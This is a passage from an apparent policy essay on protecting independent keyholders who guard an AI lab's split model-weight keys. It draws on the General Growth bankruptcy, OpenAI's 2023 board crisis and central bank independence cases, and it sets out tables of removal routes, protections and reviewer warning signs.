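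Several lenders asked Gropper to dismiss the bankruptcy cases of about 20 subsidiaries, arguing that the subsidiaries had filed in bad faith. He refused in August 2009. He called the firing "admittedly surreptitious", but the lenders conceded that the subsidiaries' governing documents did not forbid it. The documents did not require cause, advance notice or anyone else's consent.

Gropper also wrote that the lenders "were mistaken" if they believed an independent manager could sit on a board solely to vote against bankruptcy. The documents required the independent managers to consider only the interests of the subsidiary and its creditors, with the qualification "to the extent permitted by law". Delaware law required the managers of a solvent company to consider its shareholders, which here meant the rest of the General Growth group.

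The two original managers voted for bankruptcy at the subsidiaries where they still had seats, so replacing them elsewhere may have changed nothing. Even a perfect removal clause wouldn't have given the lenders the veto they thought they had, because whoever held it had a legal duty to people who wanted the bankruptcy approved. A charter needs to state whom the keyholders serve and when they must refuse, in a legal form that lets that duty override the shareholders' interests.

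#### What the lenders asked for afterward

The lenders addressed both problems when they settled. Kaye Scholer's *General Growth Properties Project-Level Lenders Fare Well in GGP Bankruptcy Plan* (2009), a law firm's note to clients, describes terms covering 92 properties and about $9.7 billion of debt. Each subsidiary would have two independent directors. The lender would get at least 15 business days' notice before the company replaced one, and could reject the replacement if it had a reasonable objection. Under the plan, directors deciding on a future bankruptcy would have to ignore the parent company's interests and consider the lender's, as far as the law allowed. The parties were still discussing whether to turn the subsidiaries into limited liability companies, because Delaware lets such companies restrict their managers' duties more than corporations can.

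The lender's right to reject a replacement director had a large exception. Its consent was automatic if the new director came from a corporate services provider, as the original managers had. Such a provider may need the borrower's goodwill to win its next contract, so the company could choose a replacement with a commercial reason to be agreeable.

Another term discouraged bankruptcy by making a subsidiary's ultimate parent liable for the whole loan if the subsidiary filed voluntarily again. Under an ordinary mortgage of this kind, the lender could pursue little beyond the mall. A large customer could ask an AI company for a similar term, such as a payment due if the company dismisses a keyholder without a ruling from the outside panel. That might restrain a company that cares about money, but probably not a leader about to seize something far more valuable.

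*Integration and Securitization*, a later article from the American Bankruptcy Institute, goes further and discusses requiring notice and cause for removing a director, to discourage "director shopping", or replacing directors until one agrees. Under a loan clause collected by Law Insider, the borrower can remove an independent director only after one of a defined set of events, and must give the lender five business days' notice with its reasons and the name of the replacement. No removal or resignation takes effect until a successor is in place.

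That last sentence would be valuable in a custody charter, but only if the company doesn't pick the successor. If outsiders do, the old keyholder stays until they find someone they trust, whereas the company could quickly appoint a friend.

These clauses show what lenders thought had gone wrong, but not whether the clauses work. Kaye Scholer warned against simply copying the settlement into other deals, because a court was about to approve this one and the same terms might not be enforced elsewhere.

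### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In the fall of 2023, a nonprofit board of six people governed OpenAI. Three worked there: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, none of whom held shares in OpenAI.

That October, Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic. Altman and Sutskever discussed whether she should leave the board, and Sutskever later testified that at one point he had supported her leaving. She stayed, and a few weeks later Sutskever joined the three independent directors against Altman.

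On November 17 they announced that they were removing Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board (OpenAI, 2023). They also removed Brockman as chairman. Toner later gave a fuller explanation in testimony, describing "a pattern of behavior" that involved Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). She was testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026).

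The directors had the right to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", though Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without warning key stakeholders or letting Altman respond to their concerns, and hadn't expected the firing to destabilize the company.

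#### How the directors lost

Opponents of OpenAI's directors didn't need a vote to put pressure on them. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* recounts that executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned.

Microsoft made the staff's threat to leave credible. It had invested $13 billion, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, according to Fortune (2024). Nadella testified in 2026 that he had offered to create an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any employees who left, California Insider reports. Staff could therefore leave together and keep working with the same colleagues and a rich sponsor. According to an account quoted in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Microsoft also helped choose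 the new board.

The directors came under personal pressure too. In *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*, Robison (2023) reports Toner's account of an "intimidation" tactic by a company lawyer, who suggested that the directors could be breaching their legal duties if OpenAI fell apart. Toner disagreed. By Sutskever's account, when executives said that destroying the company would betray its mission, she replied that it could be consistent with the mission. She may have been right in law, because a nonprofit's directors serve its purpose and not its investors. But Sutskever changed sides within days and later testified that he had signed the employees' letter to try to save the company.

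Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner and Sutskever left the board, as did McCauley, who resigned after Altman's reinstatement, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Only D'Angelo stayed. The directors had not lost their legal powers, but if they had kept using them, they might have governed a company with almost no staff.

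The board was overpowered, but it also contributed to its own defeat. It gave employees very little explanation for firing a popular leader and endangering their jobs and shares, so their anger wasn't surprising. The board might have done better if it had first collected its evidence, heard Altman's reply and prepared Microsoft for the news, though these preparations might also have leaked and ended the attempt sooner.

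#### What keyholders could expect

A keyholder's refusal is much less provocative than firing the chief executive. The leaders stay in their jobs, the products keep running, and few engineers would resign because a keyholder refused to let the company copy its weights to a new building. But a refusal that delayed a major release or cut the value of employees' shares might cause an employee revolt much like OpenAI's.

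The charter can at least make it less useful to force a keyholder to resign. Outside appointers would choose the successor, and the company would have to wait six months before repeating the refused request, as it would after a removal. Keyholders also need their own lawyer and a fund that covers claims against them, both paid for in advance. Without their own lawyer, someone in Toner's position has to judge alone whether the company's lawyer is right. Keyholders should also be free to publish a short reason for a refusal, leaving out anything sensitive, because lab leaders can more easily turn the staff against them if they stay silent.

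Giving protected keyholders custody of the weights wouldn't stop employees from leaving. Those who joined a rival couldn't take the locked weights, but with enough money and computing power they could train a similar model there, where no keyholder would guard it.

OpenAI has since made its chief executive harder to remove. Bylaws it adopted in October 2025 require a two-thirds vote of the for-profit company's nonemployee directors, whereas a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026) attributes this account to an analysis by David Schizer, a law professor and expert witness for Musk. A supermajority rule protects whoever holds the job it covers, and this one covers the chief executive, whom keyholders may have to refuse.

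### Why some kept their seats

| Position | Who could remove them | On what grounds | Who could enforce the protection | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook privacy committee member | Shareholders with two thirds of the votes | Privacy work or a pretext; for unrelated reasons, a simple majority is enough | FTC, through the courts | The company can't amend the rule |
| Facebook compliance officer | Majority of the privacy committee | Any | FTC, through the courts | The chief executive doesn't decide |
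| Data protection officer in Germany | The employer | Good cause | Labor courts, if the officer sues | The employer has to justify the dismissal |
| General Growth independent manager | The company that owned the subsidiary | Any | Nobody, since no rule forbade the removal | No notice, cause or outside consent |
| OpenAI director | Fellow directors | None needed, because the directors resigned | No court could have kept the staff from leaving | Staff and Microsoft could act together |

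The positions with an outside enforcer look safest, but the people who hold them can't block anything. Facebook can launch a product over its privacy committee's objections, and a company can overrule its data protection officer. By contrast, General Growth's managers could have prevented a bankruptcy, and OpenAI's directors had dismissed the chief executive. Keyholders would have that kind of power, so Facebook's uneventful record is weak evidence that its rules would protect them well enough. Similarly, governments took more interest in choosing central bank governors when those governors controlled interest rates.

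The General Growth lenders also stood to lose money if a director gave way, an incentive that a charter can't easily create. It led them to demand notice once they understood the problem, and it gave them good reason to read the notices. A university that appoints a keyholder loses nothing directly when the company replaces that person. Notices should therefore also go to an insurer or a large customer, preferably one whose contract lets it stop paying.

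## Testing a draft charter against the ways to replace a keyholder

General Growth's managers and OpenAI's directors lost their seats without anyone breaking the rules for those seats. A drafter can look for similar gaps by taking the part of lab leaders who want one particular request approved, and working out which moves the charter still allows. They have ten main routes:

1. dismiss a keyholder on a pretext;
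2. let a refuser's term run out and decline to renew it;
3. suspend a keyholder or cut off their access;
4. put in an acting replacement;
5. fill ordinary vacancies with allies;
6. add seats and fill them;
7. lower the threshold;
8. amend the charter or abolish it;
9. cut keyholders' pay, staff, information or legal cover;
10. press a keyholder to resign or to approve.

Leaders can also use several routes in turn, as happened in Argentina. In 2010 President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner's government began funding its spending from the central bank's reserves, and the governor, Martín Redrado, resigned. According to *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (Binder, 2024), a "more compliant" governor replaced him, and in 2012 a rewritten charter let the government borrow more of the reserves.

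### What each protection does alone

The table shows what each protection would do by itself against leaders who exploit every gap in its wording. "Blocks" means that the route fails, "delays" that it takes longer, and "exposes" that leaders have to reveal their intentions to people who might object. A "neutral judge" is an outside panel that must uphold a charge before a dismissal takes effect.

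| Route | Outside appointment | Staggered terms | For-cause grounds | Neutral judge | Staying in post during a dispute | Notice and reasons | Removal only on re-issue of the share | Locked amendment rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal on a pretext | Delays | No effect | Exposes | Blocks | Delays | Exposes | Blocks | No effect |
| Non-renewal | Blocks | Delays | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Delays | No effect |
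| Suspension | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Blocks | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Acting replacement | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Delays | No effect | Blocks | No effect |
| Filling vacancies with allies | Blocks | Delays | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Delays | No effect |
| Adding seats | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Delays | Blocks |
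| Lowering the threshold | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Delays | Blocks |
| Amending or abolishing the charter | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Delays | Blocks |
| Cutting pay, staff, information or legal cover | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Pressure to resign or comply | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

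Having outsiders appoint keyholders only delays leaders who can dismiss keyholders at will, because they can keep finding pretexts to dismiss the outsiders' choices until one agrees to cooperate. Leaders can also choose acting replacements themselves if the rule covers only permanent appointments, as presidents have done by installing acting inspectors general without Senate confirmation. And an amendment could add an eighth seat and let the company fill it. The charter should therefore have outsiders make every temporary appointment and fill every seat added later.

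A list of for-cause grounds forces leaders to make a specific charge that other people can check. But if the chief executive also judges the charge, the dismissal can take effect the same day. Having a panel judge the charge instead prevents this, but the panel still needs the list. Without the list, it has to decide for itself what "cause" means, as the Supreme Court did in Lisa Cook's case.

A panel with power only over dismissals can't stop a suspension. The EU Court of Justice treated Latvia's ban on its central bank governor performing his duties as a removal, but took a year to annul it. It is safer for the charter to state that keyholders keep their key share and vote, with a narrow emergency exception controlled by the panel.

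Making removal depend on re-issue of the share is a stronger protection than it looks, because leaders who can't get a fifth approval also can't get the fifth keyholder they need to issue the share. For the same reason, they can't install an acting replacement. An ordinary succession would only be delayed, because a court may enforce the keyholders' duty to issue a share to a properly appointed successor. Leaders who have validly added a seat or lowered the threshold could ask a court for a similar order. If they abolish the charter, the existing weights stay locked, but the company no longer has to lock its next model.

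Locked amendment rules do not protect against the first five routes, but every other protection depends on those rules. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque studied central bank laws in 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that 76 countries had weakened their bank's legal independence at least once. Fifteen of those had reversed earlier reforms on a large scale.

### How long the fifth approval takes

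Suppose four of the seven keyholders approve a request, three refuse, and the lab leaders need one more approval. The first four rows below assume that the leaders choose successors and a successor gets a working share immediately. That is realistic if the company owns the devices or the threshold is only a rule in its software.

| Rules in force | Leaders' fastest move | Wait for the fifth approval |
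|---|---|---|
| At-will removal | Dismiss a refuser and appoint a friend | None |
| 30 days' notice, with leave and acting replacements allowed | Put a refuser on leave and name a stand-in | None |
| 30 days' notice, with both banned | Dismiss a refuser and wait | Until day 31 |
| No early removal, one expiry a year | Wait for a refuser's term to end | A few days to five years |
| Full set of protections | Persuade an independent keyholder | No fixed date |

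Officials are sometimes removed without warning or explanation. In August 2020 President Edgar Lungu of Zambia fired the central bank governor, Denny Kalyalya, over a weekend and gave no official reason. GlobalCapital reported that Zambia's bonds and currency fell sharply, but this happened after Kalyalya had been removed.

The second and third rows differ only in whether the charter bans putting a keyholder on leave and appointing an acting replacement. Without that ban, the keyholder keeps their salary and job title for the 30 days, but someone else can vote in their place.

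If one keyholder's term expires each year, leaders could have to wait five years. More likely, they filled the last four vacancies with the four willing keyholders, in which case they would wait a year at most.

Under the full set of protections, the company would have to bring a charge against one of the keyholders who refused. If the charge is a pretext, the panel rejects it within 44 days, and the request still has four approvals.

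If the charge is true, the keyholder is removed, outside appointers choose the successor, and the company has to wait six months before repeating the request. The request could then be approved no sooner than about seven and a half months after the charge, and only if someone the leaders didn't choose finds it acceptable. The company could also wait for a refusing keyholder's term to expire, but outsiders would fill that seat too.

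An honest company would face the same wait. If three keyholders wrongly refuse to let it move the weights out of a building with a security flaw, its only quick options are to offer a better argument or make a narrower request.

### Adding a seat instead of removing anyone

Leaders can also get their fifth approval without removing any of the three refusers if they create an eighth seat, give it to a friend and leave the threshold at five. The four willing keyholders and the new one make five. The refusers still have seven-year terms, for-cause protection and a neutral judge, but their three refusals no longer block approval.

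With n seats and a threshold of k approvals, blocking takes n − k + 1 refusals. With seven seats and a threshold of five, that is three refusals, but adding an eighth seat without changing the threshold raises it to four. The number stays at three only if the threshold rises by one with every added seat. Under that rule, if three of the original seven keyholders refuse and leaders add m friendly seats, the leaders have 4 + m approvals and need 5 + m, so they remain one short however many seats they add.

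A threshold of "two thirds of the seats, rounded up" doesn't rise fast enough. It goes from five to six when the company adds an eighth seat but stays at six when it adds a ninth, so adding two friendly seats would give the company enough votes.

Lowering the threshold to four is simpler still, since the leaders already have four approvals and need no new appointee.

If the key itself is properly split, four willing keyholders can't produce an eighth share or convert the existing shares to a lower threshold without a fifth. The danger is greater when there is no dispute. A year before one arises, all seven might agree to add a colleague with hardware expertise and issue the share without much thought about how it changes the arithmetic.

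New models give the company another loophole, because it will normally generate a new key for each one and could split the next key so that any four shares open it. The locked part of the charter therefore has to fix the number of seats and the threshold for every future key.

Governments have made similar changes to who makes a decision. In 2018 New Zealand amended its central bank law so that a committee, instead of the governor alone, would set monetary policy. Binder notes in a 2024 chapter that the committee controversially includes a Treasury representative. A committee can make better decisions than one person, and a company may likewise have good reasons to add keyholders. The charter can allow this if the outside appointers consent and fill the new seats, and if the threshold rises too.

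### Pressure that leaves everyone in office

No protection in the table stops lab leaders from pressuring a keyholder. If an outside body appoints keyholders, lab leaders gain less by forcing one to resign, but they have no need to replace a keyholder who gives in and approves what they want.

Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used country reports to track whether 118 central banks came under political pressure from 2010 to 2018, and whether they resisted or gave in. About 10% faced pressure in an average year. In a later chapter that extends the data to 2019, 39% had faced pressure at least once. Most of the pressure was for easier monetary policy.

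Legal independence made almost no difference to how often a central bank came under pressure. Türkiye's central bank scored about 0.9 out of 1 for legal independence, near the 90th percentile, but faced pressure in 60% of quarters. Binder's blog post, which has the same title as the 2021 paper, mentions a partial exception in lower-income countries, where stronger legal independence went with slightly less pressure. Countries with more checks and balances also faced less pressure.

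These figures probably miss a lot of pressure, because country reports rarely record private phone calls. The index of legal independence also covers much more than a governor's tenure. Even so, a drafter shouldn't expect keyholders with secure tenure to be free from pressure, because leaders who can't dismiss someone have more reason to try persuasion and threats.

Michael Gavin and Mark Manger found that the most populist governments could get interest rates lowered by 0.3 percentage points through public attacks, without changing the law, according to Central Banking's *Populists can pressure central banks to cut rates, paper finds*. Scheurer and colleagues suggest that this may be why such governments don't dismiss governors more often.

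A central bank can concede a fraction of a point on interest rates, but a keyholder can only approve or refuse a request. The closest equivalent to a partial concession is a request that leaders have trimmed until it looks harmless, such as one to keep a copy of the weights for only two weeks. But a two-week copy is as dangerous as a permanent one if someone can copy it again in that time.

#### The investigation of Jerome Powell

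President Trump wanted lower interest rates, and he and his deputies made at least 100 public statements attacking Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, or pressing him to cut rates. In January 2026 federal prosecutors served two subpoenas on the Federal Reserve's board, seeking records about the costly renovation of its buildings and Powell's testimony to Congress about it. Powell made the subpoenas public two days later. Powell (2026), *Statement by Federal Reserve Chair Jerome H. Powell*, describes them as a threat of criminal indictment that should be seen in the context of the administration's "ongoing pressure".

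The board, not Powell personally, asked a court to throw out the subpoenas. Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia did so in March (*In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 2026). He found that the subpoenas' main purpose was to make Powell yield or resign. Prosecutors had declined his offer to review their evidence in private.

Boasberg also held that the stronger the evidence of a bad motive, the more the government has to show to justify a subpoena. A custody charter could have its panel apply the same rule. If the company brings a charge against a keyholder a few days after a refusal, and the chief executive has been threatening the keyholder for months, the panel should require better evidence than it otherwise would.

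The Justice Department closed the investigation in April, then asked Boasberg to vacate the rulings as moot, according to Law360's *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2026). In the fall, the Federal Reserve's inspector general found no evidence that Powell had committed a crime but faulted the bank's management of a project whose cost had more than doubled. The department then ruled out a new criminal investigation (Brown, 2026, *DOJ says it won't reopen probe into Fed's Powell*). That week, Trump again called on Powell to resign.

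The pressure on Powell may have backfired. His term as chair ended in May, but he stayed on as a governor, at first giving the investigation as his reason. That separate term runs to January 2028. Rugaber and Boak (2026), in *DOJ investigation of Powell sparks backlash, support for Fed independence*, reported that news of the investigation had emboldened the central bank's defenders.

A keyholder would have a harder time than Powell did. Powell was famous, the board had lawyers, and the President had published much of the evidence against himself. Lab leaders would more likely make threats in private.

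#### The Greek governor and his family

Yannis Stournaras, the governor of the Bank of Greece, faced other pressures besides the failed prosecution of his wife. DW's *Tsipras and the central bank* reports that one minister said he would have resigned in the governor's place, and that a member of parliament from the smaller governing party threatened to drag Stournaras out of the bank. Police later raided the office of a company his wife owned. She said the "real goal" was her husband, according to Central Banking's *Greek central bank governor is ‘the real goal’ of police raid*.

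Prosecutors also accused Stournaras himself of taking bribes as finance minister, then dropped the charges (Central Banking's *Greek authorities drop corruption probe into governor*). An acquittal and a dropped case don't prove the investigations were a pretext, since honest prosecutors lose cases too. But the investigations strained the governor whatever the motive, and his security of tenure didn't protect his wife.

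In February 2019 a deputy minister phoned Stournaras to tell him how to do his job and allegedly leaked the conversation. Stournaras published a statement about the call and asked the prime minister to protect the bank's independence (Proto Thema, *BoG Governor Stournaras's allegations against Minister Polakis on illegal phone recording*, 2019).

#### Cutting the money

Cutting keyholders' budget puts pressure on them without requiring anyone to accuse them of misconduct. The White House withheld funding from the inspectors general's council in 2025, and Congress ended the Corporation for Public Broadcasting by withdrawing its money. The damage may take time to appear. Jung and colleagues found that a central bank's financial independence mattered for monetary discipline at least over longer horizons. Keyholders who lose their technical adviser to budget cuts can still refuse requests, but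 after a year or two they may no longer understand what they are approving.

### Pay, legal cover and a record of pressure

**Fixed pay** removes the easiest threat leaders can make against a keyholder, which is to cut their pay. The charter should set pay for the whole term on the day of appointment, with increases tied to a published inflation index. It should also ban bonuses and company shares, because leaders who can award extra pay can also withhold it. The company would pay the full amount, plus a budget for staff, into an account that a third party controls. This ties up money and means a keyholder who does little still gets paid, but the cost is small compared with the value of the weights.

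The charter needs a separate rule on the information keyholders receive, because repeated failure to answer requests on time is a ground for removal. A company could send a keyholder 2,000 pages the night before a deadline, or nothing at all, and then allege neglect. The response period should therefore start only when the keyholder has the complete file and access to an adviser. Until then, the keyholder's vote counts as a refusal.

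**Indemnity** is a promise to pay someone's legal costs and any damages they owe because of their work. Keyholders might need it because shareholders could sue them for refusing a profitable request, and even a hopeless lawsuit is expensive to defend. Immunity, which stops a case, has to come from the law, and central bankers often lack it. In Central Banking's *Governors still lack immunity* (2026), 44 of 64 central banks said their governor had no immunity from prosecution, and eight reported partial immunity.

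Khan (2018), in *Legal Protection*, a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, treats legal protection as a support for independence that calls for stronger accountability in return. For keyholders, that could mean having their legal bills paid as they arrive, but having to repay the money if the panel finds that they took a bribe or leaked secrets. The cover should continue for several years after a keyholder's term ends, because a company can wait until then to sue.

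Whether it should extend to relatives is less clear. The Greek case is a good argument for covering a spouse whose legal trouble appears to stem from the keyholder's job. But that coverage would be hard to define, and insurers might not sell it. A capped sum that the panel can release seems a workable compromise.

**Paid counsel** means lawyers whom the keyholders choose and the company can't dismiss. The keyholders should also be able to go to court as a group. Otherwise a keyholder under attack has to decide alone whether to fight, perhaps while worrying about money. The Federal Reserve's board could challenge the subpoenas itself because they sought its records and, in Boasberg's view, threatened both its independence and Powell's. A charter should state that pressure on one keyholder gives all of them a right to sue.

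**A public record of pressure** would supply the kind of evidence that the Federal Reserve board's lawyers collected from public statements by the President and his deputies. Lab leaders would have to use a single written channel for anything they say to a keyholder about a pending request or the keyholder's future. If a leader phones anyway, the keyholder would write down what was said within two days and send the note to the other keyholders and the panel. The keyholders would publish the record every six months, leaving out technical secrets.

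Leaders could get around this rule by going through a mutual friend, and a frightened keyholder may record nothing. The rule could also discourage engineers from giving keyholders useful informal advice, so it should cover only executives, directors, large shareholders and people acting for them. As with notices of dismissal, the record helps only if someone can act on it. For example, an insurer or a large customer could have a contract that lets it suspend its dealings with the company if the panel finds that leaders threatened a keyholder.

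### Warning signs for an outside reviewer

A reviewer can start by scoring the draft charter's removal rules. The *Panel dataset on de jure central bank independence in 21 OECD countries* grades such rules from 1, where removal is impossible, down to 1/8, where a single executive body can remove the official at its discretion. Removal only for reasons unrelated to monetary policy scores 7/8 if the official can contest it in court and 6/8 if not. That gap looks too small for keyholders, because whether the weights stay locked may depend on getting an independent ruling before the dismissal takes effect.

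A good score also says little about practice, as the Turkish central bank shows. Scheurer and colleagues advise people who monitor central banks to look beyond departures, at changes to mandates, appointment rules and reporting requirements. For keyholders, a reviewer could check for the following:

- **Amendments soon after a refusal.** Compare the current charter with the original, especially the number of seats, the threshold and the list of events that need consent.
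- **Early departures.** One resignation a year may be normal for seven people. Two refusers who leave within months of the same request deserve a private interview, away from the company's lawyers.
- **Expired seats.** A keyholder who has stayed more than 60 days past the end of a term may be serving at the company's pleasure.
- **Suspensions and charges.** Count how many the company sought, how many followed a refusal and how many the panel rejected.
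- **Late files.** Measure the time between the complete file's arrival and the deadline, and see whether the company labels most requests urgent.
- **Money.** Check that the accounts for pay, staff and legal costs hold what the charter requires, and that nobody at the company approves individual bills.
- **Changed votes.** Look for a keyholder who refused a request and later approved nearly the same one, then check the record of contacts for the weeks between.
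- **Working shares.** Ask the keyholders to open a dummy file with five shares, then to try with four. Check where each device is and who can reset it.
- **Missing models.** Compare the models the company has trained with those in custody. If it has trained three new ones and locked none, the keyholders may be guarding weights that nobody wants any more.

An empty record of contacts could mean that leaders left the keyholders alone or that the keyholders were afraid to write anything down. The reviewer should therefore interview each keyholder separately, and also interview former keyholders, because they have less to lose.
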